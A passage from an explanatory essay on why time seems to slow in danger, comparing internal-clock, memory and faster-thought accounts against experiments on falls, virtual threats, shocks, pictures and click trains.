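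The number of pulses is the pulse rate multiplied by the time. Suppose the pacemaker emits 10 pulses a second. A fall of 2.5 seconds then yields 25 pulses, and someone who has learned that 10 pulses make a second judges its duration correctly. If fear raises the rate by 36%, to 13.6 pulses a second, the same fall yields 34 pulses. Someone who still counts 10 pulses as a second will judge that it lasted 3.4 seconds.

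The error arises only because the rate has changed. Someone whose pacemaker had always run at 13.6 pulses per second would have learned that 13.6 pulses make a second, and would judge the duration of the fall as accurately as anyone else.

A fast clock has the opposite effect when people produce an interval instead of estimating one. A person asked to say when five seconds are up waits for 50 pulses. This takes five seconds at 10 pulses a second but only 3.7 seconds at 13.6, so the person stops more than a second too early. Estimates that are too long and productions that are too short therefore both point to a faster clock.

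The stopwatch test after the free fall mixed the two tasks, because the volunteers timed a mental replay instead of naming a number of seconds. A volunteer who had counted 34 pulses during the fall and was calm again would need 3.4 seconds to replay them. But Stetson and colleagues took this measurement just after the fall. If the volunteer's clock was still running at 13.6 pulses per second, the replay would take 2.5 seconds and the overestimate would disappear. So a fast clock could have produced the longer estimates that Stetson and colleagues attributed to memory, but it could also have run without affecting the estimates.

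### Attention and missed pulses

Pulse rate alone cannot explain why exciting and absorbing activities often seem short. In *Time Perception in Virtual Reality*, Syrigou, Stoforou and Kourtesis (2025) describe a common addition to the model, an attentional gate between the pacemaker and the accumulator. The gate is wide and lets most pulses through when people attend to time, but it narrows when something else occupies them, so fewer pulses are counted.

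If a distracted person misses a fifth of the pulses, they count 20 instead of 25 during a 2.5-second fall, and it seems to last 2 seconds. If fear also raises the pulse rate by 36%, they count about 27 and estimate 2.7 seconds. A person who missed just over a quarter of these faster pulses would count 25 and judge the fall correctly. Fear plausibly both distracts people and speeds up the clock, so under the model it could lengthen estimates, shorten them or leave them unchanged. That makes it easy to fit the model to a result afterwards. An experiment tests the model only if the experimenters say beforehand which effect should be larger, or measure attention separately.

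Attention also explains why prospective and retrospective estimates differ. People who know they will be asked can track the time, but the more demanding their other tasks are, the more pulses they miss and the shorter their estimates tend to be. When the question is unexpected, a busy interval tends to produce a longer estimate because it has left more to remember. Ten hectic minutes in a kitchen can therefore seem short to a cook who was tracking the time and long to one who only thinks about it afterwards.

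Accident survivors always estimate duration retrospectively. An internal clock could explain their estimates only if the brain kept a count without being asked to and stored it until someone asked. That may well happen, but it is an extra assumption. Laboratory work on the internal clock rarely tests it, because participants who have answered one question about duration expect another.

### From William James to the amygdala

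The idea that people judge past time by what they remember is older than the internal clock model. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James observed that time full of varied and interesting experiences seems "short in passing, but long as we look back", while the reverse is true of empty time. James wrote that a week of travel may seem like three in memory, and that a month of sickness hardly yields more memories than a day.

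Reports of slow motion fit only half of James's rule. A crash is eventful, so by that rule it should seem short while it is happening and long in retrospect. But survivors say it seemed long at the time, so James's observation extends to accidents only if they are wrong about how long it seemed.

The psychologist Robert Ornstein made the idea more exact in *On the Experience of Time* (1969). Under his storage-size hypothesis, the remembered length of an interval depends on how much space its contents take up in memory, much as a file takes up space on a computer. Ornstein found that people judged a recording with more sounds to be longer than an equally long recording with fewer. They also judged an irregular series of sounds to be longer than a regular one, which fits the file comparison because a regular series takes less space to describe.

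Stetson and colleagues added a reason why danger would leave more in memory. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is active in fear and strengthens emotional memories. They speculated that it makes memories of a frightening event richer and perhaps lays down a second set alongside the ordinary one, and that people who later recall the event mistake the extra material for a longer stretch of time. Their paper spends only two sentences on this proposal, and they did not measure how much their volunteers remembered.

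The arithmetic of this proposal is the same as for the internal clock. If 2.5 ordinary seconds leave 25 details in memory and the fall leaves 34, a person who converts details into seconds at the ordinary rate will again estimate 3.4 seconds. A single estimate made after the event cannot show whether the person accumulated extra pulses or extra memories.

### Judging time near a precipice

An experiment from 1961 avoids this problem because people made their judgement while they were in danger. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, reports that Langer and colleagues moved people towards or away from a precipice and asked them to judge when five seconds had passed. Those moving away from the edge judged that five seconds had passed after 4.22 seconds, and those moving towards it after 3.37 seconds.

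In the internal-clock model, people moving towards the edge counted pulses 25% faster than people moving away (4.22 divided by 3.37). Both groups stopped well before five seconds, perhaps because any ride near a precipice is somewhat alarming or because people tend to stop early. The comparison between the two directions is therefore more informative than the comparison with a true five seconds.

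Richer memories are unlikely to explain this result, because people answered before the interval was over. Impatience might explain it, since someone being carried towards a drop has a good reason to declare the time up early even if their internal clock is running normally, unless they know that this won't shorten the ride. Even taken at face value, the result implies a clock running only 25% fast, which is far from slow motion.

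### Skydivers and a filmed robbery

Time perception is hard to measure well in real danger. Arstila cites a 2007 study in which Campbell and Bryant found that time seemed slower to more frightened novice skydivers, but notes that the interval lasted up to half an hour. Free fall from an aeroplane lasts about a minute and the parachute descent a few more, so the skydivers must have spent most of that half hour doing something other than falling. A frightened person waiting to jump probably thinks about the time a lot, and the attentional gate alone would then make the wait seem longer. We can therefore learn little from the study about what happens in the two or three seconds of an accident.

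In *Time went by so slowly*, Loftus, Schooler and colleagues (1987) ran three experiments in which 469 people, who were in no danger themselves, watched a short video of a bank robbery and later estimated how long it had lasted. Participants consistently overestimated its length. Women overestimated more than men in two of the experiments, and a more stressful version of the robbery led to larger overestimates than a milder one.

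Loftus and colleagues also found, in one experiment, that the accuracy of people's duration estimates was unrelated to how much of the video they could recall. In another, it was unrelated to how accurately they remembered the video. Since people erred by overestimating, a less accurate estimate was generally a longer one. If they judged duration by how much they remembered, those who remembered most should have made the largest errors, but they did not.

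A defender of the memory account can answer that this compares different people. People differ in how much they bother to write down and in how long they think half a minute feels, and these differences could easily hide a link that holds within each person. A better test would show everyone several videos and check whether each person gives the longest estimate to the one they remember best. Still, Loftus and colleagues looked for the link the memory account depends on and did not find it.

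### Fear in virtual reality

The experiment at a virtual height of 200 metres produced some results that neither theory easily explains. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat* (2024), people had to cross a grid of ice blocks hanging in the air. Some blocks cracked underfoot, and others gave way and dropped the person into a simulated fall. The crossing took 175 seconds on average, but people afterwards estimated it at 266 seconds, about 50% longer.

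The group believed that a good deal of time had passed, yet on average they felt that it had gone rather quickly. Their mean passage-of-time judgement was 6.7 on a scale from 1 (very slowly) to 10 (very quickly), with 5 for normal. People who rated time as slower also tended to give longer estimates, so the two measures were related, but one clearly cannot replace the other.

Bodily arousal should speed up an internal clock. Higher skin conductance went with slower passage-of-time judgements, but it had almost no relation to the estimates in seconds. The researchers take this as a sign that people base retrospective estimates mainly on memory. If those estimates depend on the number of memorable events, more falls through the ice should have made them longer, since falling was presumably the most memorable part of the task. Yet people who fell more often gave shorter estimates. Once the other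 measures were taken into account, this link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), so the shortening may not be real, but there was no sign of lengthening.

Syrigou and colleagues found that fear shortened time estimates when people knew in advance that they would have to estimate the duration. They had 54 adults explore three virtual scenes: a Japanese garden, a neutral room and a threatening sewer. Each scene had 48 fixed points to move through, and the next point appeared only after five seconds, so the visits were equally long. People overestimated their time in the garden and underestimated their time in the sewer, and their estimates for the room fell in between. Syrigou and colleagues explain this by the attentional gate, arguing that the sewer absorbed people's attention and so they missed pulses. If the sewer also sped up their clocks, they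 must have missed more pulses than the faster clocks added.

### Fear of something that might happen

The effect of fear seems to depend on whether people know what is coming. In *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, Sarigiannidis, Grillon and colleagues (2020) taught people a "short" and a "long" duration, such as 1.4 and 2.6 seconds. The participants then saw faces for various times in between and judged whether each time was closer to the short or the long duration. In some blocks of trials they might receive a painful electric shock at any moment, and in others they knew they were safe.

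Under threat of shock, people more often classed the time a face was shown as short. This happened in all three experiments, with 70 people in total, and the combined effect was fairly large (d = 0.68, where 0.8 counts as large). It appeared both with faces shown for less than a second and with those shown for longer. Nobody received a shock in the third experiment, so the expectation alone must have been enough. Sarigiannidis and colleagues suggest that waiting for an unpredictable shock takes attention away from timing, so people miss ticks of the mental clock.

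In two further experiments, with 60 people, a coloured pattern reliably signalled whether a shock would follow. An earlier study had found that a predictable shock made intervals seem much longer. Sarigiannidis and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They point out that participants in the earlier study received shocks during the intervals they were timing, so pain rather than fear may have been responsible.

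In a study by Cui and colleagues, participants pressed a key, waited through a blank interval of about 0.6 seconds, and then saw a frightening, neutral or happy picture. When they knew that a frightening picture was coming, they judged the wait to be longer than before a neutral one. When the pictures came in random order, they judged the wait before a frightening picture to be shorter. In a second version of the random-order test, the difference was about 5%.

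The shortening is small, and both results only just reached statistical significance, but the order of events makes it interesting. People could not know what kind of picture was coming until the interval was over, so their clocks cannot have run differently before frightening pictures. Whatever changed their judgement must have acted afterwards, on the stored count or on the decision. Cui and colleagues suggest that the fright disrupted working memory, which was still holding the count. This is evidence that emotion can alter the remembered length of an interval that has already ended, as the memory account requires, although the interval shrank rather than lengthening as that account predicts.

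These experiments show that fear does not always make time estimates longer, although a possible shock over the next few minutes is a very different threat from a lorry crossing into one's lane.

### Memorable pictures

If rich memories make events seem longer, memorable things should seem longer than forgettable ones. Ma, Cameron and Wiener (2024), in *Memorability shapes perceived time (and vice versa)*, tested this with photographs already rated for memorability by how often people recognise them later. Twenty-eight people saw the photographs for 0.3 to 0.9 seconds and classed each showing as short or long. They chose "long" more often for the more memorable pictures, and judged the durations of those pictures more consistently.

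In a second test, 21 people held down a key for as long as they thought each picture had been on the screen. Again, the more memorable pictures seemed to last longer. Judging by the published coefficient, people would hold the key only about 0.03 seconds longer for the most memorable picture than for the least memorable. The participants came back the next day for a surprise memory test. According to the summary in *The speed limit of visual perception* (Wiener, Mondok and colleagues, 2026), they were more likely to recognise the pictures for which they had held the key longer, even among equally memorable pictures.

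The timing of the judgements does not fit the memory account, although the result seems to support it at first. People judged each picture within a second or so of seeing it, long before they could have looked back on a richly stored event. They also had better memory a day later for the pictures they had judged as lasting longer, which suggests that a single cause during viewing produced both effects.

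Wiener and colleagues looked for that cause with an artificial neural network that processes a picture in eight steps. They measured how quickly the network's uncertainty about the content fell from step to step, and called this the picture's speed. In a group of 20 people who saw pictures of equal memorability, the faster pictures seemed to last longer, and people recognised them better the next day. Recognition differed by about 17 percentage points between groups of pictures. Wiener and colleagues suggest that faster pictures set off a stronger response in the visual system, which both lengthens the perceived duration and makes the picture easier to remember. But in another group of 20, who saw the very fastest pictures, greater speed made the pictures seem to last less time.

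So rich memories and long estimates can occur together without either causing the other. In accidents, too, a strong response to danger could both make a crash seem longer at the time and leave vivid memories of it. Anyone who studied only the survivors' recollections might then wrongly conclude that the memories had made the crash seem longer.

The picture experiments are also evidence against the idea that people judge duration by the amount of material stored in memory. In two further experiments with a total of 102 people, Ma and colleagues varied how large the space in a photograph looked and how cluttered it was. Pictures seemed to last longer when the space looked larger and shorter when it was more cluttered. A picture of a full pantry surely takes up more room in memory than one of an empty warehouse, so under Ornstein's hypothesis it should seem to last longer. However, Ornstein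 was concerned with periods of minutes that people remembered afterwards, not glimpses that they judged on the spot.

A simple internal clock doesn't explain these results any better. If its pacemaker ticks the same way whatever a person looks at, it is not obvious why a memorable photograph would seem to last longer than a dull one, or why people would time it more precisely.

### The memory account, premise by premise

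As an explanation of felt slowing, and not just of long estimates, the memory account needs four claims:

1. Danger makes the brain store more about an event than it would store about an ordinary event of the same length.
2. People judge how long a past event lasted by how much they remember of it.
3. They therefore overestimate how long the danger lasted.
4. Because of this error, they come to remember the event as having happened in slow motion, although it did not seem slow at the time.

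There is good evidence that danger generally strengthens memory, but the effect is uneven. About half of the police officers Artwohl studied had lost their memory of part of the shooting. If the officers with these gaps were the ones for whom time sped up, the gaps could help the memory account explain their experience. A survey could check this by comparing each officer's answers about memory loss and the speed of time.

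Ornstein's recordings give some support to the claim that people judge duration by how much they remember, but Loftus and colleagues found no sign of this with the robbery video. People often overestimate how long frightening events last, but not always, as the sewer and the unpredictable shocks show.

The last claim is the most doubtful, and Arstila raises one of the main objections to it. A person who works out that a fall must have lasted a long time forms a belief about its duration, whereas survivors report the experience of seeing things move slowly. Arstila asks how a mistaken estimate could turn into the memory of such an experience.

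A defender of the memory explanation can reasonably reply that anyone who replays the same movement over a longer time replays it more slowly, as with ordinary footage played at reduced speed. The faller remembers dropping 31 metres. If the fall took 2.5 seconds, the average speed was 12.4 metres a second, but if the faller remembers it lasting 3.4 seconds, the average speed in memory is only 9.1. The faller may then mistake the slowness of the replay for slowness during the fall.

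This would explain how a memory could come to be in slow motion, but not why other vivid memories play at normal speed. Someone may recall in great detail how a birthday cake slid off its plate and still remember it falling at the usual speed. The size of the effect is also a problem, because a replay stretched by 36% would look only slightly sluggish, while survivors speak of seconds that felt like minutes. The difference could be explained if memories of real accidents were much richer than those of an amusement park ride, but nobody has shown that memories become several times richer, or that duration estimates grow in proportion.

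Arstila also argues that the memory account predicts the opposite of the fast thinking that people report. If a person has ten thoughts during a 2.5-second fall, they are thinking at a rate of four thoughts a second. If they later remember the fall as lasting 3.4 seconds, the same ten thoughts come to fewer than three a second. Survivors should therefore report that their thinking slowed down, but most of those Noyes and Kletti surveyed said it had sped up.

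The argument assumes that people remember all their thoughts, but they forget most of them. Of ten thoughts in an ordinary 2.5 seconds, a person might later recall two, or 0.8 a second. If fear makes the person remember eight of ten thoughts from a 2.5-second fall, and the fall seems to have lasted 3.4 seconds, the remembered rate is 2.4 a second. Thought would seem to have tripled in speed although it ran at its usual rate. The figures are invented, but they show that the memory account is compatible with racing thoughts as long as fear increases the number of remembered thoughts by a greater proportion than the remembered duration. Its defenders would then have to explain why remembering four times as many thoughts adds only a third to the remembered duration. Perhaps people know that falls are short and adjust their estimates.

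Arstila considers a different defence, that the mind invents the extra thoughts afterwards, and objects that some survivors saved their lives by acting on their thoughts. This is a good objection to the idea that the thoughts were invented, but it does not count against the idea that people really had them and would normally have forgotten them, unless there were more thoughts than anyone could usually have in that time.

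Arstila asks what evolutionary advantage a mechanism that changes memories after danger has passed could have over one that speeds up thought during the danger. But an animal that remembers exactly how it nearly died can better avoid the same danger next time. The misjudged duration could be a harmless side effect of that detailed memory.

The case for the memory account also rests partly on ruling out a change in perception. Stetson and colleagues found no improvement in vision and concluded that the slowing occurs in memory, not perception. Phillips objects that this assumes a change in perceived duration would have to bring sharper temporal resolution. A faster internal clock might lengthen perceived duration without sharpening vision. People would count more pulses during the fall, but the digits on their wrists would stay as blurred as before.

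This doesn't make the clock a better explanation of slow motion, because extra pulses, too, only lengthen the estimated duration. Stetson and colleagues mention laboratory work in which people judged a stimulus to last longer than it did, yet its flicker did not seem slower or its pitch lower, as they would in a slowed-down film. Arstila adds that a faster clock doesn't explain the unusually sharp hearing some survivors report. Both theories best explain modest errors in estimating duration, and neither explains on its own why the world would seem to move in slow motion.

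### How to tell a fast clock from dense memories

The two theories do disagree about when the error arises, and experiments can exploit that.

| Test | If fear speeds up the clock | If fear makes memories denser |
|---|---|---|
| People signal, while in danger, when a set time has passed | They signal too early | They signal at the usual time |
| People estimate the event again after they have forgotten many details | The estimate stays long | The estimate shrinks |
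| People go through two equally frightening events of the same length, one with more happening in it | Both seem too long by the same proportion | The busier one seems longer |

The clearest evidence that fear speeds up the internal clock would be people in danger signalling too early that an interval had passed. Langer and colleagues found this, but impatience might explain it. A free fall would remove that motive, because pressing a button would not end the fall sooner. Volunteers could press when they thought one second had passed since their release, and people on the ground could do the same after a sudden tone. If fear made the clock run 36% faster, the fallers would press after 0.74 seconds on average instead of one. If individual presses vary by about a quarter of a second, 16 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a clock that ran only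 25% faster, as in the precipice experiment, would take about 26 people in each group.

Early presses would be hard to explain by dense memories, because the fallers would be judging a second while still living through it. Presses at the normal time would be less conclusive, because people falling off a tower may be too distracted to count every pulse of the internal clock.

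## Whether thinking speeds up in danger

The faster-thought account offers an explanation of why the world would appear to move in slow motion, which a fast internal clock and dense memories do not explain. If frightened people think more in each second, less happens around them between one thought and the next, and this may make the world look slow. Arstila bases one version of this account on brain chemistry. The philosopher Ian Phillips develops another from a puzzle about how long an experience can last.

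### Norepinephrine and the sense of normal speed

Arstila looked for a brain mechanism that responds to threats, acts within the few seconds of a car crash and affects many mental abilities at once. The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, meets all three conditions. It is the brain's main source of norepinephrine (noradrenaline), a chemical messenger involved in the fight-or-flight response. Its cells fire 100 to 150 milliseconds after an important stimulus, and their fibres reach the whole cerebral cortex.

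According to Arstila, norepinephrine narrows attention and makes it easier to shift, improves working memory, and makes decisions faster and more accurate. Nerve cells also respond sooner to a new stimulus, but temporal resolution doesn't necessarily improve.

The evidence for these effects comes from undramatic situations. The figure of 100 to 150 milliseconds is from monkeys watching for a cue in a vigilance task, and some of the evidence on decisions is from monkeys making simple choices. This evidence shows that the system reacts quickly and helps with the task at hand, but not how much faster a frightened person thinks. The figure is also the delay before the cells fire, and any effect on thought must come later. This delay hardly matters in a fall of 2.5 seconds. But the cyclist in Taylor's pilot study thought that less than half a second passed before the truck ran over her, which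 would have left her at most 0.4 seconds of faster thinking.

Thinking fast is also different from feeling fast. Arstila draws an analogy with a runner on an unfamiliar route who notices that her heart rate is unusually high. She may be running faster than usual or she may be out of condition, and she can't tell which without knowing how far she has gone. Similarly, someone who sees a robot turning champagne bottles for the first time can't tell whether it is working quickly or slowly. Arstila concludes that people must have a background sense of how fast things normally happen relative to their own attention, decisions and actions.

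Suppose a driver needs 0.2 seconds to shift attention from the steering wheel to an approaching car moving at 20 metres a second. The car travels four metres during each shift, and the driver has learned to expect that. If fear cuts the time to 0.1 seconds, the car travels only two metres, as if it were going at half its speed. The driver's expectation has not had time to change, so the car seems slow.

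There is some experimental evidence for such expectations. Arstila describes a 2006 experiment by Stetson, Eagleman and others in which people pressed a key and saw a flash after a short fixed delay. They grew so used to the delay that the flash seemed to coincide with the key press. When the experimenters removed the delay, people reported that the flash came before they had pressed the key. So people learn how soon an effect should follow their action, and they keep expecting that delay after it is gone. But the experiment tested only the delay between one action and one result, which is weak evidence that people have an expected pace for everything they see and do.

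Arstila uses adaptation to answer the obvious objection that coffee may quicken people's thinking but doesn't put the world into slow motion. Caffeine builds up gradually, so expectations have time to adjust. Arstila says the same about the volunteers in the free-fall experiment, who got used to their rising norepinephrine while they put on a harness, rode up the tower and waited. This is less convincing, because the drop itself presumably raised it further. The argument would also rule out almost any experiment on danger as a test of the theory, since experimenters have to warn their volunteers.

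Arstila also suggests that the slow motion might be a common illusion, repeated many times. When you glance at a clock, the second hand sometimes seems to pause before it moves. A frightened person who shifts attention rapidly might see a series of pictures that each seem to last too long in the same way. This would resemble slow replay, because the person would have more time to study each picture but wouldn't see more pictures. However, someone looking for a jar on a crowded shelf also shifts attention constantly, and doesn't see the shelf in slow motion.

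### The climber's one-second fall

Phillips describes a climber who falls for one second and says that the fall seemed to last much longer, for instance ten seconds. A natural interpretation is that the climber experienced the fall as lasting ten seconds. Phillips combines this interpretation with the common-sense principle that an experience lasts as long as the event in it seems to last. For example, when a singer holds a long note, your experience of the note seems to go on for as long as the note does. Together, the interpretation and the principle imply that the climber's experience of the fall itself lasted ten seconds. It would then have had nine seconds left when the climber hit the ground, even if the impact knocked the climber unconscious.

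The problem remains even if people do not perceive time in seconds. Measured in heleks, a Hebrew unit of three and a third seconds, the experience would last three heleks, which is still longer than the fall. One could give up the principle, or agree with Stetson and colleagues that the slowing exists only in memory. Phillips instead rejects the assumption that we perceive durations as absolute amounts. On his view, we perceive only how long one thing lasts compared with another.

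In an accident, everything outside appears to slow down together, so no outside event can serve as a standard. Phillips argues that people can always compare events with their own stream of thinking, imagining and remembering. Suppose the climber normally has four thoughts a second but has 40 during a one-second fall. The fall then seems to last as long as 40 thoughts normally take, which is ten seconds. The experience still lasts only one second, so no part of it has to continue after the impact.

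On this view, the climber's experience is accurate, because the fall did last as long as 40 thoughts. The climber is wrong only if they convert thoughts into seconds at the usual rate and conclude that the fall took ten seconds.

Phillips argues that this also explains why survivors say both that the world slowed down and that their thoughts sped up. If they had perceived the world as slow in absolute terms, they would have no reason to add that their minds were racing. If they perceived only a change in how fast they were thinking relative to events around them, they can describe it either way. The world seems slow when they judge by how much thinking usually fits into a second, and their minds seem fast when they judge by how much usually happens around them in that time. One of Noyes and Kletti's survivors came close to describing such a relation, saying that their thoughts suddenly quickened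 and that "my movements, in relation to them, seemed extremely slow".

Phillips also argues that faster thinking better explains what slow motion might be for. Some psychologists suggest that slow motion helps animals survive. If a sabre-toothed tiger only appears to run slowly, its prey gains no time to escape, but faster thinking would give the prey more chance to work out where to hide. The tiger's apparent slowness would then be a by-product. This is a good reason to think that faster thought, rather than an illusion, would be the useful part of the response, but it isn't evidence that thought speeds up, because animals can lack abilities that would be useful to them.

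The two versions differ in how easily they can explain slow motion in people who act without thinking. Phillips needs an increase in conscious activity, while Arstila can appeal to shifts of attention that a person barely notices. The police officers who reported slow motion but little or no conscious thought are therefore a problem for Phillips. He could reply that the officers were asked about thought given to their actions, and that they may have been thinking about other things, as the officer who puzzled over floating beer cans was.

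### Goody's patient and changes that nobody notices

Arstila takes an example from William Goody, a neurologist whose report Oliver Sacks retold in the New Yorker in 2004. Parkinson's disease had made one of Goody's patients extremely slow. When Goody asked about this, the patient said that his movements "seem normal unless I see how long they take" by the clock, and that the ward's wall clock seemed to run exceptionally fast.

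The patient moved slowly, and whatever he used to judge his speed had apparently slowed too. If his arms alone had slowed, he should have noticed them lagging behind his intentions, much as the accident survivor noticed movements lagging behind thoughts. The clock showed the difference because it was outside him and had kept its usual pace.

A dripping tap illustrates when someone would notice such a change. Suppose a person normally has four thoughts a second and the tap drips once a second, so they have learned to expect four thoughts between drips.

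| What changes | Thoughts per second | Drips per second | Thoughts per drip | Expected per drip | How the tap seems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Normal |
| Thinking suddenly doubles in speed | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 | Half as fast |
| Thinking suddenly halves in speed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Twice as fast |
| Thinking and the tap both double | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Normal |
| Thinking doubled long ago | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Normal |

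If everything in a person's mind and body doubles in speed, the person can't detect the change from within. Speech, movement and thought keep their usual proportions, so the person still has as many thoughts while saying a sentence as before. They notice the change only when they watch something outside themselves, such as water falling from a tap, and only until they get used to its slower apparent pace. Time therefore feels slower only when the mind speeds up relative to the world and the person's expectations have not yet adjusted.

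The fourth row is a small version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which everything on a copy of Earth happens twice as fast. Nobody there could discover the difference by comparing one thing with another. Phillips concludes that a person on the fast Earth would experience durations exactly as their counterpart here does, while Peacocke uses the case to argue the opposite. The table can't settle that dispute, because it shows only what people could notice.

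Goody's patient fits the table's third row, but he is also a problem for Arstila. Parkinson's disease usually develops over years, so if expectations adapt to gradual changes, as they are supposed to with coffee, the patient should have got used to the ward clock long before Goody asked about it. Perhaps his slowness came and went, or perhaps people adapt to some changes much more easily than to others. Either explanation would make adaptation a less dependable answer to the objection about coffee.

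### Speeding people up with clicks

Timing someone's thoughts in real danger is impractical, so psychologists at the University of Manchester tried to speed up thinking without frightening anyone. They used a click train, typically five seconds of regular clicks at five per second, after which people tend to overestimate how long the next thing lasts. In four experiments with different timing tasks, reported in *Speeding up an internal clock in humans?* (1996), the clicks changed people's judgements by about 10% on average.

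In 2011 Luke Jones, Clare Allely and John Wearden tested whether clicks also help people get more done in the same time. Jones (2012), in *Time and information processing*, describes four tasks, each of which followed either clicks or silence:

- People pressed a button when a cross appeared in one of four boxes. In the hardest version, each box had its own button. They reacted faster after clicks.
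- People decided whether the answer to a displayed sum was right. They were faster after clicks here too.
- People saw nine letters for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and reported as many as they could. They recalled more letters after clicks.
- People saw 80 pictures for a fifth of a second each and later tried to pick them out from among 80 new ones. They recognised more of those that had followed clicks.

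White noise did not improve performance, so the gain from clicks doesn't seem to come just from hearing a sound before the task. The researchers also repeated the letter task and found that people judged the display to last longer after clicks. Jones calls the improvement "modest" but considers the link between judged duration and processing speed important.

This is the most direct evidence that something that lengthens duration estimates can also speed up simple mental work. It is weaker evidence about danger, because clicks don't appear to trigger the bodily side of the fight-or-flight response. The Manchester laboratory found that they had no effect on skin conductance, muscle activity or heart rate. Clicks do share an effect with signs of threat, though. In two experiments by the psychologist Jason Tipples, with 67 people in total, clicks and angry expressions both made faces seem to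 stay on the screen longer.

In a later study, *Does Preference for Abstract Patterns Relate to Information Processing and Perceived Duration?*, Palumbo, Ogden and colleagues (2015) had 24 people rate how long chequered patterns lasted after clicks, white noise or silence. The patterns seemed longer after clicks than after silence (p = 0.003), but not reliably longer than after white noise (p = 0.47). White noise did not differ reliably from silence either, so its effect may lie between those of clicks and silence. That makes it a less secure control than Jones's argument requires. The experiment measured only judgements of duration and liking, so it did not test whether the faster reactions replicate.

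Palumbo and colleagues also found no sign that clicks had a larger effect on longer patterns. A faster internal clock should add more to a pattern shown for 1.5 seconds than to one shown for half a second, and Jones says it normally does. With 24 people and a seven-point scale, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

Moving objects look faster after clicks, according to Palumbo and colleagues, which is harder to reconcile with slow motion. If clicks sped up the mind as danger is supposed to, the objects should look slower. Makin, Lawson and colleagues (2013) link the effect to the brain's signals about the eyes' own movements, because it disappeared when people followed a target across a textured background, which gave them other cues to the target's speed. The illusion may therefore have little to do with thinking, but it does mean that a treatment can lengthen duration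 estimates and quicken reactions without making events look like a slow-motion film.

### Counting dots while judging time

The click experiments compared average results under different conditions. Wutz, Shukla and colleagues (2015), in *Expansion and Compression of Time Correlate with Information Processing in an Enumeration Task*, instead tested whether people do better on the trials when something seems to last longer. Participants watched a series of displays of green dots, with one display of red dots among them. An unusual item in a series often seems to last longer than it does. On each trial, people counted the red dots and said whether that display had lasted longer or shorter than the green ones.

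In one experiment the green displays lasted 1,050 milliseconds. To seem equally long, a red display had to last only 986 milliseconds when people counted correctly, but 1,073 milliseconds, about 9% more, when they miscounted. In another experiment, with a different range of durations, the figures were 784 and 905 milliseconds, or about 15% more.

A longer display gives people more time to count, which could be enough to link correct counts with answers of "longer". So in a final experiment, Wutz and colleagues showed every red display for the same time. People still counted correctly more often when they judged the display to be longer (p = 0.002).

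We would expect this if the mind sometimes runs a little faster and people sense the extra time, but two simpler explanations are possible. Someone who is paying close attention may both count better and catch more pulses of an internal clock. Or someone who gets to the last dot before the display vanishes may infer that the display lasted a while. In most of the experiments, people gave the number before judging the time, which makes such an inference easy. Wutz and colleagues present the result as a correlation, and it does not show that faster processing made the display seem longer.

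Mental work can also have the opposite effect. Jones describes experiments in which people did a rapid series of additions and then immediately judged or produced a short duration. The results were the reverse of those with clicks, as if the additions had slowed the internal clock. These experiments show that hard thinking does not reliably make time seem longer, though they don't directly contradict Phillips, because people did the sums before the interval rather than during it.

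### How much faster people would have to think

None of these experiments shows a change nearly as large as survivors describe. If thinking ran 10% faster, a fall of 2.5 seconds would hold as much thought as 2.75 ordinary seconds. Phillips's climber would need to think ten times as fast, and Heim's figure was a hundred times. Arstila does not say how much norepinephrine speeds anything up. Fear may well have a larger effect than a train of clicks, but the effect would have to be vastly larger to match survivors' accounts.

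The speed of nerve signals also limits how much people could speed up. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a fifth of a second. At ten times the speed it would take 20 milliseconds, which is roughly how long a nerve signal takes to travel from the brain to the hand. Thinking without moving avoids that delay, but it still depends on signals passing between nerve cells, which takes time.

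Heim described about eight things that went through his mind, from the snow at the foot of the wall to the blue heaven. If they took five to ten seconds, as he estimated, he had roughly one thought a second, which doesn't seem beyond an ordinary mind. If they all occurred during a two-second drop, the rate was four a second. The Vietnam pilot's dozen actions in three seconds also come to about four a second.

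The cyclist's account implies faster thinking. She described at least four fairly elaborate thoughts in what she took to be less than half a second, or more than eight a second. But a small error in estimating such a short time changes the rate a lot. If a second and a half passed, the rate falls to fewer than three a second. These counts are crude, because nobody knows where one thought ends and the next begins, and Heim saw his past life as a whole series of images. Still, most of the accounts seem to require only quick, orderly thinking, rather than thinking at ten or a hundred times the usual speed.

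Concentration might account for some of the rest. People ordinarily spend some of their thinking on idle matters, while someone in danger may give all of it to one problem and so make more progress without any single step going faster. This could explain why people are surprised at how much they thought of, but it doesn't help Phillips much. In his theory, idle thoughts also count towards the total, so replacing them with useful ones would not make the fall seem longer.

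### Remembered thoughts and trained actions

Phillips treats the reports of racing thoughts as strong evidence that mental activity speeds up. But these reports come from memory too, and fear may only have made people remember more of their thoughts. Charles Darwin, one of Phillips's examples, wrote more than half a century after a childhood fall that the number of thoughts that passed through his mind as he fell "was astonishing".

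Reports that combine slow motion with fast thought are therefore compatible with both the memory account and Phillips's relative view. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to measure thinking during the danger.

Phillips warns that giving frightened people a standard test may not show whether their thinking speeds up, because someone who is extremely anxious or manic may think faster and still do worse. The caution is reasonable, but it could make the theory very hard to refute if good scores count in its favour and bad ones don't count against it. One remedy would be to count all the sums a person attempts, including the wrong ones. If fear speeds up thinking but makes it disorderly, the number of attempts should rise even as accuracy falls.

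Unlike a memory, a successful action leaves results that other people can see, but those results show only that the right response came quickly. Arstila supports the argument from survivors' life-saving actions with Heim's claim that people in danger often act on long and fully conscious trains of thought. That claim rests on the climbers' own descriptions of what went on in their minds. As the car slid, a driver in one of Noyes and Kletti's reports went over lessons from driver's education. Like the pilot with his drilled procedures, the driver was recalling answers that someone had worked out beforehand. Police forces also train officers so that they can respond without stopping to think.

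## Slowed time in flow, in sport and under drugs

Athletes, like police officers, train until they can respond without stopping to think, and some also report slow motion. Taylor quotes the sprinter Steve Williams, who said that in a well-run 100 metres the "10 seconds seems like 60", and the American footballer John Brodie, who felt he had "all the time in the world to watch the receivers run their patterns". People who take LSD or psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, sometimes say that time almost stopped while they were lying on a sofa.

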